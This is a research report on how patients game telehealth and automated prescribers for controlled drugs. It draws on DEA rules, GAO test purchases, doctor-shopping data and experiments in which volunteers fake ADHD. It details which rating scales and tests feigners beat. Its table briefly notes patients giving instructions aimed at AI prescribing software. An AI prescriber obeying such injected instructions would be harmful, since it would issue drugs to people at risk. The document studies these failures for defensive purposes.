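# Patients Who Game Automated Prescribers: Lessons from Telehealth and Controlled Drugs

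## How controlled drugs are prescribed online and how patients get round the checks

Telehealth is medical care at a distance, by video, telephone or written messages. In the United States it has become an ordinary way to get a prescription, including for controlled substances. These are drugs such as Adderall, Xanax and oxycodone, whose prescribing the law restricts because people can misuse them. Most patients who ask for these drugs want treatment for a condition they have. Some don't have the condition, or already get the drug from someone else, and give whatever answers will get them approved. This is called gaming, which means getting approval by giving a decision procedure the answers it rewards instead of true ones.

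Remote prescribing of controlled drugs is common. In its *Fourth Temporary Extension of COVID-19 Telemedicine Flexibilities for Prescription of Controlled Medications* (2025), the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA), the federal agency that polices these drugs, quoted unpublished figures from 258 organizations. Prescribers there wrote an estimated 44.6 million controlled prescriptions in 2024, and more than 7 million of those, about 16%, were written without a prior in-person examination.

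### Schedules and the valid prescription

US law sorts controlled substances into five schedules by their accepted medical use and how readily people abuse or come to depend on them. Schedule I is for drugs with no accepted medical use, such as heroin. Schedule II is the strictest class that doctors can prescribe from, and DEA's *Drug Scheduling* lists the opioids oxycodone and fentanyl and the stimulants Adderall and Ritalin among its examples. Schedule III includes ketamine and testosterone, Schedule IV includes Xanax, Valium and the sleeping pill Ambien, and Schedule V includes cough preparations with a little codeine. The stimulants matter most here because they are the standard treatment for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD), which clinicians diagnose largely from what the patient tells them.

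A prescription for any of these drugs is valid only if an individual practitioner issues it for a "legitimate medical purpose" in the usual course of professional practice, according to *Purpose of issue of prescription* in the eCFR, the government's online edition of its regulations. An order that fails this test is not legally a prescription, and both the person who issues it and a pharmacist who knowingly fills it are subject to penalties.

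Neither half of the test depends on whether the patient told the truth, so a patient's lie doesn't settle whether the prescriber broke the law. A doctor who takes a proper history and believes a good liar still appears to have written a valid prescription, while one who approves requests without reading them probably has not, even if every patient was honest.

### The checks between a request and a drug

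An ordinary prescription passes six checks, roughly in this order. The clinic establishes who the patient is. The prescriber takes a history (symptoms, past treatment, other drugs) and then examines the patient, which can reveal signs that contradict the patient's account. The next check is a query to the prescription drug monitoring program (PDMP), a state database of the controlled drugs that pharmacies have dispensed to each patient. The prescriber then weighs all this and decides whether to prescribe. Finally, the pharmacist, who has what the regulation calls a "corresponding responsibility", decides whether to fill the prescription.

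These checks can fail even at in-person visits. Without a shared medical record, physicians often have to rely on what a new patient tells them about care from other doctors, according to McDonald and Carlson's *Estimating the Prevalence of Opioid Diversion by "Doctor Shoppers"* (2013). The PDMP is meant to fill that gap, but CDC's guide *Prescription Drug Monitoring Programs (PDMPs)* notes that the database helps only if the prescriber checks it, and that pharmacies report at intervals ranging from under five minutes to a month, so a recent purchase may not show. The PDMP is also split into separate state systems. When DEA considered requiring some remote prescribers to check every state's system, it concluded in *Special Registrations for Telemedicine and Limited State Telemedicine Registrations* (2026) that a nationwide check was impracticable.

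Congress made a physical examination compulsory because it is the check that online prescribing most directly removes. The Ryan Haight Act of 2008, named after an 18-year-old who died of an overdose after buying Vicodin online, requires a practitioner to examine a patient in person at least once before prescribing a controlled substance over the internet. The Federal Register (2025) defines "in person" as in the practitioner's physical presence. After one examination, even for an unrelated complaint, the practitioner may prescribe remotely to that patient indefinitely, provided each prescription still passes the ordinary test of validity. The Act also lists seven telemedicine exceptions. In March 2020, DEA used its emergency powers under one of them to suspend the requirement during the pandemic, which let practitioners prescribe Schedule II to V drugs by video to people they had never met.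 Four extensions have kept this waiver in place until the end of 2026, and DEA (2026) has announced a permanent registration system to follow it. *Telehealth Stimulant Prescribing Survives the DEA's Final Rule* (Kuntz, 2026) reports that psychiatrists and some other specialists will still be able to start patients on stimulants by video under that system.

When regulators drop the requirement for an in-person examination, they tend to rely more on other checks. For example, DEA's *Expansion of Buprenorphine Treatment via Telemedicine Encounter* (2025) requires practitioners who remotely prescribe buprenorphine, a treatment for opioid addiction, to consult the prescription drug monitoring program (PDMP) of the patient's state. The pharmacist must also verify the patient's identity before dispensing the drug.

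### Ways of gaming the process

The table lists each way patients game the system and the check that should stop it. The last row applies only where software does some of the prescriber's work.

| Way of gaming | Check meant to stop it | What changes online |
|---|---|---|
| Feigning: reporting or acting out symptoms one does not have | History and examination, plus old records or a relative's account | The history remains, often as a form or a short call. The physical examination disappears, and outside records are easy to skip. |
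| False or duplicate identities | Identity checks at the clinic and the pharmacy | The company sees an account, not a person, and one person can open several. |
| Doctor shopping: trying prescribers until one agrees, or collecting the same drug from several | PDMP query | The query works as well as in a clinic if someone makes it. Distance no longer limits how many prescribers a patient can try. |
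| Pressure: pleading, persisting, threatening to complain or leave | The prescriber's judgment | Much depends on the employer. A company that lives on subscriptions loses money on a refusal. |
| Instructions aimed at the software, in place of honest medical answers | Hard checks: rules in ordinary software outside the AI model, which nothing said in the conversation can change | The risk is new. A human doctor does not mistake a patient's message for an order from the clinic's management. |

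The pharmacist is the last check but usually sees only the finished prescription, which looks the same whether or not the patient lied to get it.

Evidence on how often patients feign symptoms is patchy. *Malingering and Stimulant Medications Abuse, Misuse and Diversion* (Sadek, 2022), a review of research on faked ADHD, reports one large study of US adults in which nearly 20% of people who had used stimulants nonmedically in the past year said they had got them from a physician by misrepresenting their symptoms. This figure doesn't show what share of all patients lie, because it covers only nonmedical users, and it misses anyone who also lied to the researchers. The review also cites work suggesting that as many as half of the students who referred themselves for an ADHD evaluation on one US campus exaggerated their symptoms. Some of those students may have wanted the extra exam time that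 a diagnosis can bring, and some may have exaggerated a disorder they really had.

Doctor shopping is easier to count because it leaves records. McDonald and Carlson analysed 146.1 million opioid prescriptions that about 37,000 US pharmacies dispensed in 2008, with each patient's purchases linked by an anonymous code. They took patients who had bought opioids in the first 60 days of the year and modelled how many different prescribers each one used over the next ten months, rather than simply labelling everyone above a set number of prescribers a doctor shopper.

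The simplest model treats new prescribers as random arrivals at a steady rate λ, so that the chance of a patient having N of them follows the Poisson distribution, e^(−λ)λ^N/N!. If all patients belonged to one population, with rates varying only by age, sex and method of payment, about 19,000 of the 19 million would have had more than five prescribers. In fact 359,000 did. A mixture of three populations fitted far better:

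P(N) = π₁P(N | λ₁) + π₂P(N | λ₂) + π₃P(N | λ₃)

Here each π is the share of patients in a population and each λ is that population's rate. Most patients were in the group that averaged less than one new prescriber over the ten months. The extreme group made up 0.7% of purchasers and averaged 32 opioid prescriptions from 10 prescribers over the year. Its members bought 1.9% of all opioid prescriptions and about 4% of opioids by weight.

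McDonald and Carlson presume that this group consists of doctor shoppers, but they had no data on diagnoses, and they say that very few of these patients can be classed with certainty as diverting drugs to nonmedical use. Some may have had real pain and badly coordinated care. The data also date from a time when most physicians did not consult a PDMP. *The majority of opioid prescriptions in Israel between 2010 and 2020* cites other studies that put doctor shoppers at between 1% and 7.5%, depending on the definition and the period. None of these figures covers stimulants or online clinics, so they give at best a rough sense of scale.

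Rejecting every patient who lies to get a prescription would not end misuse, because people with a genuine diagnosis sometimes take too much or give a few pills to a friend before an exam. *Misuse and diversion of stimulant medications prescribed for the treatment of ADHD* (Forrest, Chen and Jagadheesan, 2025) pooled surveys of people who had a stimulant prescription and found that 22.6% reported misusing the drug in the past year and 18.2% reported selling it or giving it away. Many of the surveys covered US college students, and the results varied widely. In the largest survey, of 10,000 US adults, 11.7% of those who had ever had a prescription reported misuse in the past year.

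### Two kinds of error

A prescriber can make a false approval, giving the drug to someone who should not have it, or a false refusal, denying it to someone who should.

Some of the harm from a false approval falls on other people, through diversion, but much of it falls on the patient who deceived the prescriber. Stimulants raise heart rate and blood pressure, which can be serious for someone with a heart condition, and misuse adds to the danger. Bolt and Tuan (2025), in *Characterizing Prescription Stimulant Use in Adults with Overdose Involving Psychostimulants*, studied 15,744 US adults with a stimulant-related overdose and found that 17.7% had an earlier stimulant prescription and 43.2% had a previously identified substance use disorder. These figures don't show that the prescriptions caused the overdoses, but a patient asking for stimulants may also have a substance use disorder. Schneberk,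 Raffetto and colleagues (2020), in *Opioid prescription patterns among patients who doctor shop*, describe people who doctor shop for opioids as vulnerable patients, and the clinician's dilemma as how to treat them while managing the risk.

Wrongly refusing patients treatment gets less attention, perhaps because nobody is prosecuted for it. Forrest and colleagues link untreated ADHD to worse educational results, more road accidents and other injuries, and a higher risk of substance use disorders. They also cite evidence that stimulant treatment reduces suicide attempts among young people with ADHD. Yet practitioners say they hold back from prescribing because they fear misuse. Similarly, McDonald and Carlson describe under-treatment of pain as widespread in the US, even after years of rising opioid sales.

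Because the large majority of patients are probably honest, even a decent check can refuse more honest patients than deceptive ones. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that 50 of 1,000 requests are deceptive, and that a screening rule catches 80% of those while wrongly flagging 10% of the rest. The rule stops 40 deceptive requests and misses 10, but it also turns away 95 people who needed the drug, so about 70% of its refusals are mistakes. A stricter rule catches a few more deceptive requests but usually turns away more honest patients. McDonald and Carlson found the same problem in real data. Any fixed cut-off on the number of prescribers misclassified many patients, and no cut-off balanced the errors in the two directions.

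A doctor who has time can ease this trade-off by asking another question, requesting old records or offering a different treatment, but a system that can only approve or refuse has no such way to reduce its errors.

### Degrees of automation

An automated prescriber is a system that uses a form, a fixed procedure or an AI model to make most or all of the decision about whether a patient gets a drug. Simple versions existed before the Ryan Haight Act, when some providers approved hundreds of online prescriptions a day with a mouse click, according to KevinMD's *Telemedicine should be easy. Here's why it's not* (2018). Each order carried a doctor's name, but the decision was largely based on the questionnaire. According to the National Law Review's *Telemedicine Prescribing and Controlled Substances Laws*, the Act in effect banned prescribing controlled drugs on the basis of a form alone.

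At companies further along the range, a clinician speaks briefly to the patient, and company procedure largely determines what happens next, including whether refills go out without another conversation. Next comes software that interviews the patient and drafts a decision for a clinician to sign. At the far end, an AI model conducts the exchange and sends the prescription to the pharmacy itself. The valid-prescription test refers to an individual practitioner, so for a controlled drug it seems to require a licensed person who is responsible for the decision. But a clinician who signs 300 drafts a day may add little more than the doctor with the mouse did.

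When an online prescribing system issues too many prescriptions, its records rarely show why. McDonald and Carlson observe that because doctor shoppers present false symptoms, each of their prescriptions will carry a diagnosis that looks legitimate. A hurried clinician's misdiagnosis of an honest patient would look legitimate too. Telling the two apart takes other evidence, such as internal company messages, court testimony, prescribing data from before and after a change in the law, and experiments in which the researchers know who is lying. The cases that follow, from the online pharmacies of the Ryan Haight era to the telehealth companies Cerebral and Done Global and the first AI prescribers, provide some of each. The question in these cases is how much of the overprescribing came from patients who gamed the process, from companies that profited when those patients succeeded, and from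 rules that no longer required an examination.

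## Prescribing from an online questionnaire

An online questionnaire is the simplest automated prescriber. The customer chooses a drug, answers a fixed list of questions about symptoms, illnesses and other medicines, and pays by card. A clinician, who usually never meets the customer, looks over the form and approves it if none of the answers is disqualifying. A pharmacy then posts the drug.

An online questionnaire is easy to game because the customer can read all the questions before answering. Most adults know that reporting a history of heart trouble might hold up an order for Viagra. In a consulting room, the doctor chooses each question based on the last answer, and the patient often can't tell what the doctor is looking for. A fixed form doesn't allow this kind of follow-up. Someone who is turned down can change an answer and resubmit, or fill in a similar form on another site.

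A clinician's review does little to catch customers who lie on the questionnaire, because the clinician sees only their answers, and consistent false answers look the same as true ones. The review can still protect honest customers who don't know that a drug would harm them. So the questionnaire's value depends heavily on whether customers have a reason to lie.

Some early sites hardly required the customer to lie. DEA's *Dispensing and Purchasing Controlled Substances over the Internet* (2001) describes medical questionnaires with most answers already filled in, so that a customer who changed nothing would qualify for the drug.

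### The online pharmacies of 1999 to 2008

Doctors were prescribing Viagra from web forms by 1998, and within a few years other sites were selling addictive painkillers and sedatives in much the same way. Ryan Haight, after whom Congress named the 2008 Act, was a 17-year-old honors student and varsity tennis player from California when he ordered Vicodin, a brand of the opioid hydrocodone, from one of these sites. At the Senate Judiciary Committee hearing published as *Rogue Online Pharmacies* (2008), his mother said he had overstated his age, invented an injury and made up the name of a doctor. Robert Ogle, a physician who never saw or examined him, wrote the prescription, and Clayton Fuchs's Mainstreet Pharmacy delivered the drugs to the family home. Haight died in February 2001. According to his mother's written statement, *Testimony of Francine Haight* (2007), Ogle and Fuchs made millions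 selling drugs, and both went to federal prison.

The patient clearly made up the information, but this took very little skill. An identity check would have exposed the false age, and a phone call would probably have shown that the doctor didn't exist. Ogle and Fuchs sent the drugs anyway. Their business earned money from the orders it filled, so they had little reason to look for grounds to refuse one.

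Congress's investigative agency, the General Accounting Office (GAO, now the Government Accountability Office), tested how easily customers could buy prescription drugs online. For GAO's *Internet Pharmacies* (2004), staff tried to place up to ten orders for each of 13 drugs, using a different website each time. They placed 90 orders and received 68 packages, 45 of them without supplying a prescription. Of the 29 US sites that delivered, 24 issued the prescription themselves based on a questionnaire. All 18 Canadian sites required a prescription from the patient's own doctor, while 18 of the 21 sites in other countries required none.

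For hydrocodone, GAO staff placed ten orders and received nine packages, all without a prescription from a patient's doctor. These figures aren't an approval rate, because GAO left out orders that sites would not accept and, for narcotics, avoided sites that insisted on a doctor's prescription. GAO also warned that its findings don't generalize, since nobody knew how many online pharmacies existed. Stronger painkillers were harder to get. The investigators could place only one order for OxyContin, and the manufacturer found the tablets were counterfeit or otherwise not comparable to the real product.

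GAO staff placed nine orders for Clozaril, an antipsychotic whose users need regular blood tests because it can cause a fatal blood disorder, and received none. A US pharmacy also declined an order for the acne drug Accutane because the prescribing doctor was not on a national registry. A customer can't get past a registry of doctors by changing an answer on a form, but it wasn't a complete barrier, since six packages of Accutane did arrive.

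In *Internet Pharmacies*, a separate statement to a Senate subcommittee, Robert Cramer (2004) described how eight of the hydrocodone purchases were made. On each form, a GAO employee claimed to be in pain and to have taken the drug before under a doctor's care. Five sites sent the drug after receiving the form and card details. The other three sent it after telephoning to ask about the need for the drug and past use of it.

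One of the sites that telephoned had told customers they must have a complete physical examination. On the phone, the doctor's representative instead offered to sell the customer paperwork for $49, which the customer's own physician could fill in later, and promised a 30-day supply right away. The prescribing doctor told an investigator that staff always confirmed earlier treatment with the patient's previous physician, but the number staff had called was the customer's own. The doctor also said that 90% of the business was hydrocodone.

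GAO's employee paid this site $239 for 60 tablets that cost about $26 at a local pharmacy. The doctor described the business as a service for people who couldn't afford a doctor's visit, and the comparison is slightly unfair, because an uninsured patient would have had to pay for a visit on top of the $26. But $239 is about $4 a tablet, less than the street price of $5 to $6, which suggests that the customers may have been people who would otherwise have bought the drug on the street. Across all eight sites, GAO paid between 3 and 16 times the local price. Cramer concluded that the sellers appeared to be knowingly profiting from people who might want the drug for illicit purposes. If so, the invented history on the form did little to deceive the sellers but gave them something to keep on file.

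The best contemporary source on how many such sites existed is an annual count by the National Center on Addiction and Substance Abuse at Columbia University (CASA). Its chairman, Joseph Califano, told the Senate Judiciary Committee that researchers spent 210 hours in the first quarter of each year searching for sites that advertised or sold controlled drugs. In 2007 they found 187 sites that sold them, of which 84% did not require a prescription from the patient's physician. Only two of the 187 were certified by the national association of pharmacy boards. A year later the researchers found 159 selling sites, and 135 (85%) either required no prescription or accepted a completed questionnaire, according to KFF Health News' *Many Web Sites Still Offering Controlled Substances Without Prescription, Report Finds*.

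These counts are rough. CASA's researchers bought nothing, so they couldn't be sure which sites would deliver, as the Department of Justice's *Controlled Prescription Drugs* points out. A DEA spokesman quoted by KFF Health News said that a site could open for a week, close, and reopen under another name. The same article gives a DEA estimate that controlled drugs made up 85% of online prescription drug sales, compared with 11% of prescriptions filled at regular pharmacies. A trade that served mostly ordinary patients would be unlikely to have that mix.

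Yet the online pharmacies supplied only a small share of the people who misused painkillers. In a 2007 national survey cited by the Department of Justice, 0.5% of those who had used pain relievers nonmedically in the past year said they had bought them online, while 56.5% had got them free from a friend or relative. But the survey did not measure how many pills people got, and police reports indicated that internet buyers often acquired large quantities at a time, mainly of Schedule III and IV drugs.

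Loose rules only partly explain this. DEA had already said in its 2001 guidance that a doctor hired by the pharmacy could not establish a doctor-patient relationship by reviewing a form, and that prescribing a controlled drug without such a relationship was illegal. It added that customers who gave false information could face penalties for fraud. In a 2000 GAO survey of state medical boards, 39 of the 45 that replied said that prescribing from an online questionnaire fell short of good medical practice.

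The authorities lacked a rule that was easy to apply. Francine Haight told the Senate Judiciary Committee that doctors writing these prescriptions were still saying the practice wasn't illegal. The in-person rule of 2008 made that position much harder to defend, because it depended on whether the doctor had ever examined the patient, not on what counts as professional practice.

The number of sites advertising or selling controlled drugs was already falling when Congress passed the Ryan Haight Act in October 2008. CASA counted 581 in early 2007 and 365 a year later. The Department of Justice attributes the decline to police working with internet providers, delivery services and financial companies. These firms could cut off a seller's access to the network, the post or the payment system without having to work out which customers were lying.

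### Honest answers and low-risk drugs

GAO's buyers lied about their medical histories, but in an earlier test the order forms disclosed clear reasons to refuse the drug. Eysenbach and Diepgen's *Online Prescribing of Sildanefil (Viagra) on the World-Wide-Web* (1999) describes how two German researchers posed as a 69-year-old woman with coronary artery disease, high blood pressure and obesity, who clearly should not take Viagra, and entered all of this on the forms. Of ten companies that said a physician reviewed each form, three delivered the drug. The reviewing physician gave a name in only two cases.

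The three deliveries can't be blamed on gaming, since each seller had been given the disqualifying facts. The seven non-deliveries are more encouraging, and Eysenbach and Diepgen thought the number of companies that declined was surprisingly high. But a refusal protects patients only if they don't then try another company. Someone who sent the same truthful form to three of the ten companies, picked at random, would have had a 71% chance of including at least one that delivered (1 − 35/120). With five companies, the chance rises to 92%. The sample is tiny, but the calculation shows how a few careless sellers can let a patient get the drug even when most companies refuse.

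*Online prescriptions of pharmaceuticals*, an editorial by Eysenbach (2001), describes other early tests, which gave mixed results. Testers from the magazine *Health Which?* tried to order Viagra from five services while posing as a 45-year-old man who had had a heart attack and was taking nitrates, which can be dangerous with Viagra. One service sent it. When they posed as a patient who was overweight, but not enough to qualify for the weight-loss drug Xenical, all five services delivered. Sellers seem to have taken more care where a mistake could kill quickly, though with only five orders in each test this is a guess.

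Eysenbach nevertheless thought that regulators had gone further than their evidence justified. The US Food and Drug Administration had little beyond anecdotes, such as a 52-year-old man with a history of chest pain who died of a heart attack after buying Viagra through a questionnaire. Patients with similar histories had also died after a doctor prescribed the drug in person. Sites were issuing large numbers of prescriptions, yet there were surprisingly few reports of harm. The lack of reports is weak evidence of safety when nobody follows up with the customers, but it does count against the idea that each of these sales was reckless.

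The editorial accompanied a rare direct comparison of online questionnaires with clinic visits. *Internet-based Prescription of Sildenafil* (Jones, 2001) compared 2,104 people who had sought Viagra through a physician-designed website between June 1998 and March 1999 with all 36 patients who obtained it at an inner-city medical center over the same period. According to Eysenbach, the study concluded that the online doctor had more clinically relevant information than the clinic typically gathered, and it found no evidence of harm to patients.

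The first of these findings is plausible, because a busy doctor may skip questions that a form always includes. The study supports little beyond that. Jones was the prescribing doctor, the clinic group was very small, and nobody actively followed up the online customers, so the outcomes of those who didn't write back are unknown. A complete history can also be untrue. Jones's customers had a reason to be truthful about their hearts, since a lie would mostly have endangered themselves, but some may have lied anyway to get the drug.

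More recent evidence on men's sexual health is consistent with this. *Assessment of Patient Risk Profiles*, a study of an online prescribing platform, found that the service advised almost all high-risk patients and 68.4% of low-risk patients to see a specialist in person. It is not known whether these patients made an appointment.

Eysenbach proposed a new legal class of "over-the-Internet" drugs, safe enough to prescribe from an online assessment but not to sell without a prescription. A drug would qualify if its benefits greatly outweighed its risks and prescribing it didn't require a thorough physical examination. That test seems sensible for honest patients, but it doesn't account for the many people who want controlled drugs for reasons that would not qualify them for a prescription. A questionnaire that works well for erectile dysfunction could fail badly for oxycodone, even if the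 questions were just as good.

### Weight-loss drugs today

Prescribing from a form alone is now common for drugs that are not controlled. In the TIME article *The Rise of Telehealth 'Pill Mills'*, Semuels (2026) reports that customers often arrive from a social media advertisement, and that a clinician reviews the form within minutes or hours and often issues a recurring prescription. Founders of these sites don't need medical training. They need only a website and some marketing, because other companies supply the doctors, pharmacies and legal compliance.

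Elliot Tabibian, a founder in the article who started his first telehealth site at 18, now runs a site that helps people get medical exemptions to tint their car windows. It promises a full refund to anyone who doesn't get approved. The site doesn't sell drugs, but a company that sold them on those terms would have the same incentive to approve patients, because it would keep their money only if they were approved.

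Chad Wittekind, a primary care provider in Ohio, told Semuels about a patient with a body mass index (BMI) of 18.7 who had obtained a GLP-1 drug, the class that includes the weight-loss injection Wegovy. BMI is weight in kilograms divided by the square of height in meters, and 18.7 is near the bottom of the healthy range. A person 1.65 meters tall with that BMI weighs about 51 kilograms, roughly 30 kilograms less than at a BMI of 30, the usual cut-off for obesity, so anyone in the same room would have noticed that the patient was not obese.

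The article doesn't say what the patient entered on the form. The patient may have given a false weight, or the reviewer may have seen the true one and approved the order anyway, as three of the Viagra sellers did in 1999. Only the site's records could show which happened. Either way, the case shows that patients also have a motive to lie to get drugs that aren't controlled. People want GLP-1 drugs badly enough to misstate their weight, and approval depends mainly on weight.

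Another of Wittekind's patients, an elderly man, had worryingly low blood pressure for weeks before the cause emerged. He had bought an erectile dysfunction drug from a website and was too embarrassed to mention it. Embarrassment is also a reason to offer these services, since some people will type into a form what they would never tell their regular doctor. Semuels says telehealth has unquestionably improved access to care, both for them and for people who can't easily find a doctor. But if the website doesn't tell the regular doctor what it has prescribed, the patient's secrecy can make both the website's and the doctor's checks fail.

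### Britain's verification rule

British regulators have tried to keep online prescribing while ending reliance on the patient's word. Before 2025, many British online pharmacies prescribed weight-loss drugs based on a questionnaire or photograph the customer submitted, according to *Stricter rules for online pharmacies*. It is unclear how many people got the drugs improperly. In *Pharmacies back new GPhC online weight loss jab rules* (2025), the National Pharmacy Association referred to "a small number of patients" who had obtained such medicines without a proper consultation or a check of their records, though a trade body has reason to keep that estimate low.

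The General Pharmaceutical Council (GPhC), which regulates pharmacies in Great Britain, changed its guidance in February 2025. Its *Guidance for registered pharmacies providing pharmacy services at a distance* (2025) lists medicines that are unsuitable for prescribing from a questionnaire alone, or that need extra safeguards. The list includes opioids, sedatives, stimulants and weight-loss drugs. The prescriber must independently verify what the patient has said, or refer the patient elsewhere if that is impossible.

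Under GPhC's *Providing weight management services FAQs*, a prescriber of weight-loss drugs can independently verify a patient's weight, height or BMI in person, in a live video consultation, from clinical records, or by contacting someone such as the patient's family doctor (GP). A phone call is not enough. A photograph or recorded video is also not enough on its own, partly because weight is hard to judge from an image, especially at a BMI between 25 and 30, and partly because the patient could have edited it. Since January 2026, a pharmacy that skips this verification fails its inspection, according to The Pharmaceutical Journal's *GPhC inspection framework update adds guidance on supervision, websites and weight loss* (2026).

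The GPhC also expects pharmacies to run software that warns staff when many orders go to one address, when one person uses several accounts, or when supposedly different customers use the same payment details. These warnings don't depend on what customers write about their symptoms, so a more convincing story won't prevent them. But the software presumably covers only that pharmacy's own orders. To catch someone buying the same drug elsewhere, the prescriber is supposed to get the patient's consent to contact their regular doctor and share details of the prescription. A patient who refuses may still get the drug if the prescriber judges it safe and records why. That judgment has to cover the chance that a second, undisclosed supply could kill or badly injure the patient.

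Verification creates extra work, some of it for people outside the transaction. Pulse's *Online weight-loss prescribers issued new rules that could increase GP workload* warned that family doctors might have to field the extra inquiries. The Pharmacists' Defence Association thought the rules were too weak, and its *GPhC's latest guidance on online prescribing still does not go far enough* (2025) called them a missed opportunity to protect patients.

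The critics have a point about drugs that people misuse, because a video call can reveal that someone is not overweight but doesn't show pain or poor concentration as clearly. GPhC says that prescribers should seek access to medical records before supplying medicines liable to misuse, which is a useful check if the records arrive. But its general guidance also counts "timely two-way communication with the person" as a way of verifying their information. In the American test of 2004, three of the hydrocodone sellers had this kind of conversation with GAO's invented patient, and all three sent the drug.

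## Experiments on faking ADHD

Cerebral and Done Global prescribed stimulants for ADHD, a condition that neither a video call nor a blood test can confirm or rule out. Psychologists have studied how easily people can fake it by asking healthy volunteers to try, then comparing their answers and test scores with those of real patients.

### What a diagnosis rests on

Clinicians diagnose ADHD in an adult when symptoms of inattention, hyperactivity or impulsivity began in childhood, continue now and cause real trouble in the person's life. The symptoms alone are weak evidence of ADHD, because most people have some of them some of the time. *Malingering in ADHD behavioral rating scales* (Grandjean, Hochman and colleagues, 2025) points out that this makes a feigned case hard to tell from a real one. The clinician has to judge how severe the symptoms are, how long they have lasted and what problems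 they have caused. Most of that information comes from the patient, through an interview and a rating scale on which the patient scores how well a series of statements fits.

Careful clinics also look for outside evidence. Becke, Tucha and colleagues (2023), in *Feigning Adult ADHD on a Comprehensive Neuropsychological Test Battery*, drew most of their patients from a German clinic where two experienced clinicians interviewed them, questioned parents, partners or employers where possible, and looked for signs of impairment such as a poor school or work record. The study began with 79 people, nearly all referred by doctors who suspected ADHD, and the diagnosis was confirmed in all but 16. Those 16 weren't necessarily lying, since some may have had a different condition.

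Tests of attention can't replace this work, because no single pattern of results identifies ADHD. On a test of selective attention, 51% of the diagnosed patients had at least one unusually low result, but so did 28% of the healthy controls.

A prescriber who does not consult relatives or old records therefore depends on the patient's word for nearly everything, including what happened in childhood. Some patients will be wrong without lying, and a test for lying would not catch them. According to the University of Toronto's *ADHD awareness may increase false self-diagnosis among young adults*, programs that teach people to recognize the symptoms may lead some young adults to believe mistakenly that they have the disorder.

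### How the experiments work

In a simulation study, researchers recruit healthy people, usually students, and tell them to fake ADHD during an assessment. Some volunteers get no help, some first read the official diagnostic criteria, and some learn how an assessment usually runs. Diagnosed patients and healthy controls take the same tests honestly.

The volunteers need a reason to make an effort. In *The Development of an Embedded Figures Test*, Fuermaier, Tucha and colleagues (2016) promised a tablet computer to whoever feigned ADHD best, though for ethical reasons they gave it away at random. They also told the volunteers to be realistic and avoid obvious exaggeration.

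The researchers then test how well a validity test (any measure designed to expose false answers or deliberate poor performance) separates the groups. Its sensitivity is the share of feigners it flags. Its specificity is the share of genuine patients it does not flag, so a test with 90% specificity wrongly flags one genuine patient in ten. Researchers often set specificity at about 90% to protect genuine patients, then count how many feigners the test still flags.

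### Faking a questionnaire

Rating scales are easy to fake. Grandjean and colleagues reviewed five widely used scales for adults and found that only one, the Conners' Adult ADHD Rating Scales, had a built-in way to detect feigning. Its long form has 66 statements about everyday behavior. Becke, Tucha and colleagues (2021), in *Non-credible symptom report in the clinical evaluation of adult ADHD*, added statements of their own and gave the form to 242 volunteers feigning ADHD, 100 diagnosed patients who had passed a separate validity test, and 1,001 healthy adults.

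The feigners' symptom scores were much like the patients'. A randomly chosen feigner would have a higher total score than a randomly chosen patient about 54% of the time, which is not significantly different from chance. The patients tended to score higher on inattention.

Validity indices instead count how often someone agrees with statements that honest people, with or without ADHD, rarely agree with. Becke and colleagues built a new index this way, and it flagged 71 of the 234 feigners with usable answers (30%) and 5 of 95 patients. An older one, the Infrequency Index, flagged 112 of 242 feigners (46%).

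The Infrequency Index wrongly flagged 31 of the 100 patients with ADHD, a specificity of 69%. The paper gives a specificity of 95%, but that figure appears to pool the patients with the much larger group of healthy adults, who had few symptoms to report. A prescriber needs the lower figure, because a clinic must avoid refusing people who really have ADHD.

Becke and colleagues also had data on 22 clinic patients with an ADHD diagnosis who had failed the separate validity test. The new index flagged none of them and the older one flagged six. Real feigners may be subtler than volunteers, but many of the 22 may not have been feigning. The clinic's two validity tests wrongly flag 7% to 11% of honest people, by published estimates. The clinic tested about 129 patients, so 9 to 14 of them could have failed without feigning.

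Whichever explanation is right, volunteers are a poor substitute for people who want a drug. The feigners in this study had a median age of 20, filled in the form once and could gain little more than a chance to win a tablet computer. Someone who wants stimulants has a stronger motive, may have taken them before, and can try another clinic after a refusal. However, fear of being caught presumably deters some people from faking ADHD at a clinic, and volunteers have no reason to fear it.

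The volunteers also never had to persuade a doctor who could ask follow-up questions. The experiment is good evidence that an ordinary person can fill in a questionnaire believably, but much weaker evidence of how many would get a prescription at a real appointment.

### Faking a performance

A believable test performance is harder to fake. In a typical computer test, a person responds to certain shapes and ignores others. People faking ADHD have to decide how badly to do without knowing how badly real patients usually do, and many do worse.

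In their 2023 study, Becke and colleagues gave a battery of eight computer tests to 57 adults with ADHD, 60 healthy controls and 151 people feigning ADHD. The session took about two and a half hours. The feigners had received one of three levels of coaching, the fullest of which covered how validity tests work. The researchers combined them into one group because real feigners also vary in how much they know.

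The researchers took 21 measures from the tests and set a cut-off for each that at least 90% of the ADHD patients would pass. The best single measure flagged 65% of the feigners and the worst flagged none. Counting suspicious results across the whole battery worked about as well, with 59% of feigners having five or more, compared with fewer than 10% of patients. Around four in ten feigners would still have gone undetected in an examination far longer than most telehealth appointments.

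Even these results may be slightly too favorable. The researchers chose the cut-offs using the same 57 patients on whom they reported the specificity, so the cut-offs might produce more false alarms in a new group. They had also excluded four people from the patient group for failing a validity test. That makes sense if the four were feigning, but if they were genuine patients who happened to do badly, excluding them makes false alarms look rarer than they are.

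A test designed to detect feigned ADHD did better. Fuermaier and colleagues used a task that people with ADHD perform about as well as anyone else, so the disorder can't explain a very poor score. They tested it on 51 patients and 210 feigners and reported 88% sensitivity and 90% specificity. But they had fitted the scoring formula to the same people they then classified, which usually makes a test look more accurate than it will be on new people.

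Evidence from outside this research group also supports the general pattern. Sadek cites a meta-analysis (a study that pools the results of earlier ones) that found performance tests more effective than symptom-based tests at detecting students who feign ADHD. This is a problem for remote prescribing because the rating scale is the part of an assessment that fits most easily into a short online appointment, and also the part that volunteers fake best.

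Clinics that see patients in person don't necessarily do better. Becke and colleagues' questionnaire study cites a review of psychological reports on ADHD evaluations. Only 3% of those reports mentioned a test of whether the patient's reported symptoms were credible.

### Coaching by chatbot

Before chatbots, it wasn't clear that coaching helped people fake ADHD much. In *The effects of symptom information coaching on the feigning of adult ADHD*, Edmundson, Berry and colleagues (2017) found that students who had studied the symptoms did not feign significantly better than students given no information. Research on other conditions is less reassuring. *Development of Cut Scores for Feigning Spectrum Behavior*, a paper on pain and stress questionnaires, cites evidence that the difference between feigners' and genuine patients' scores on a widely used personality test shrinks from large to moderate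 when the feigners have had some education about what they are faking.

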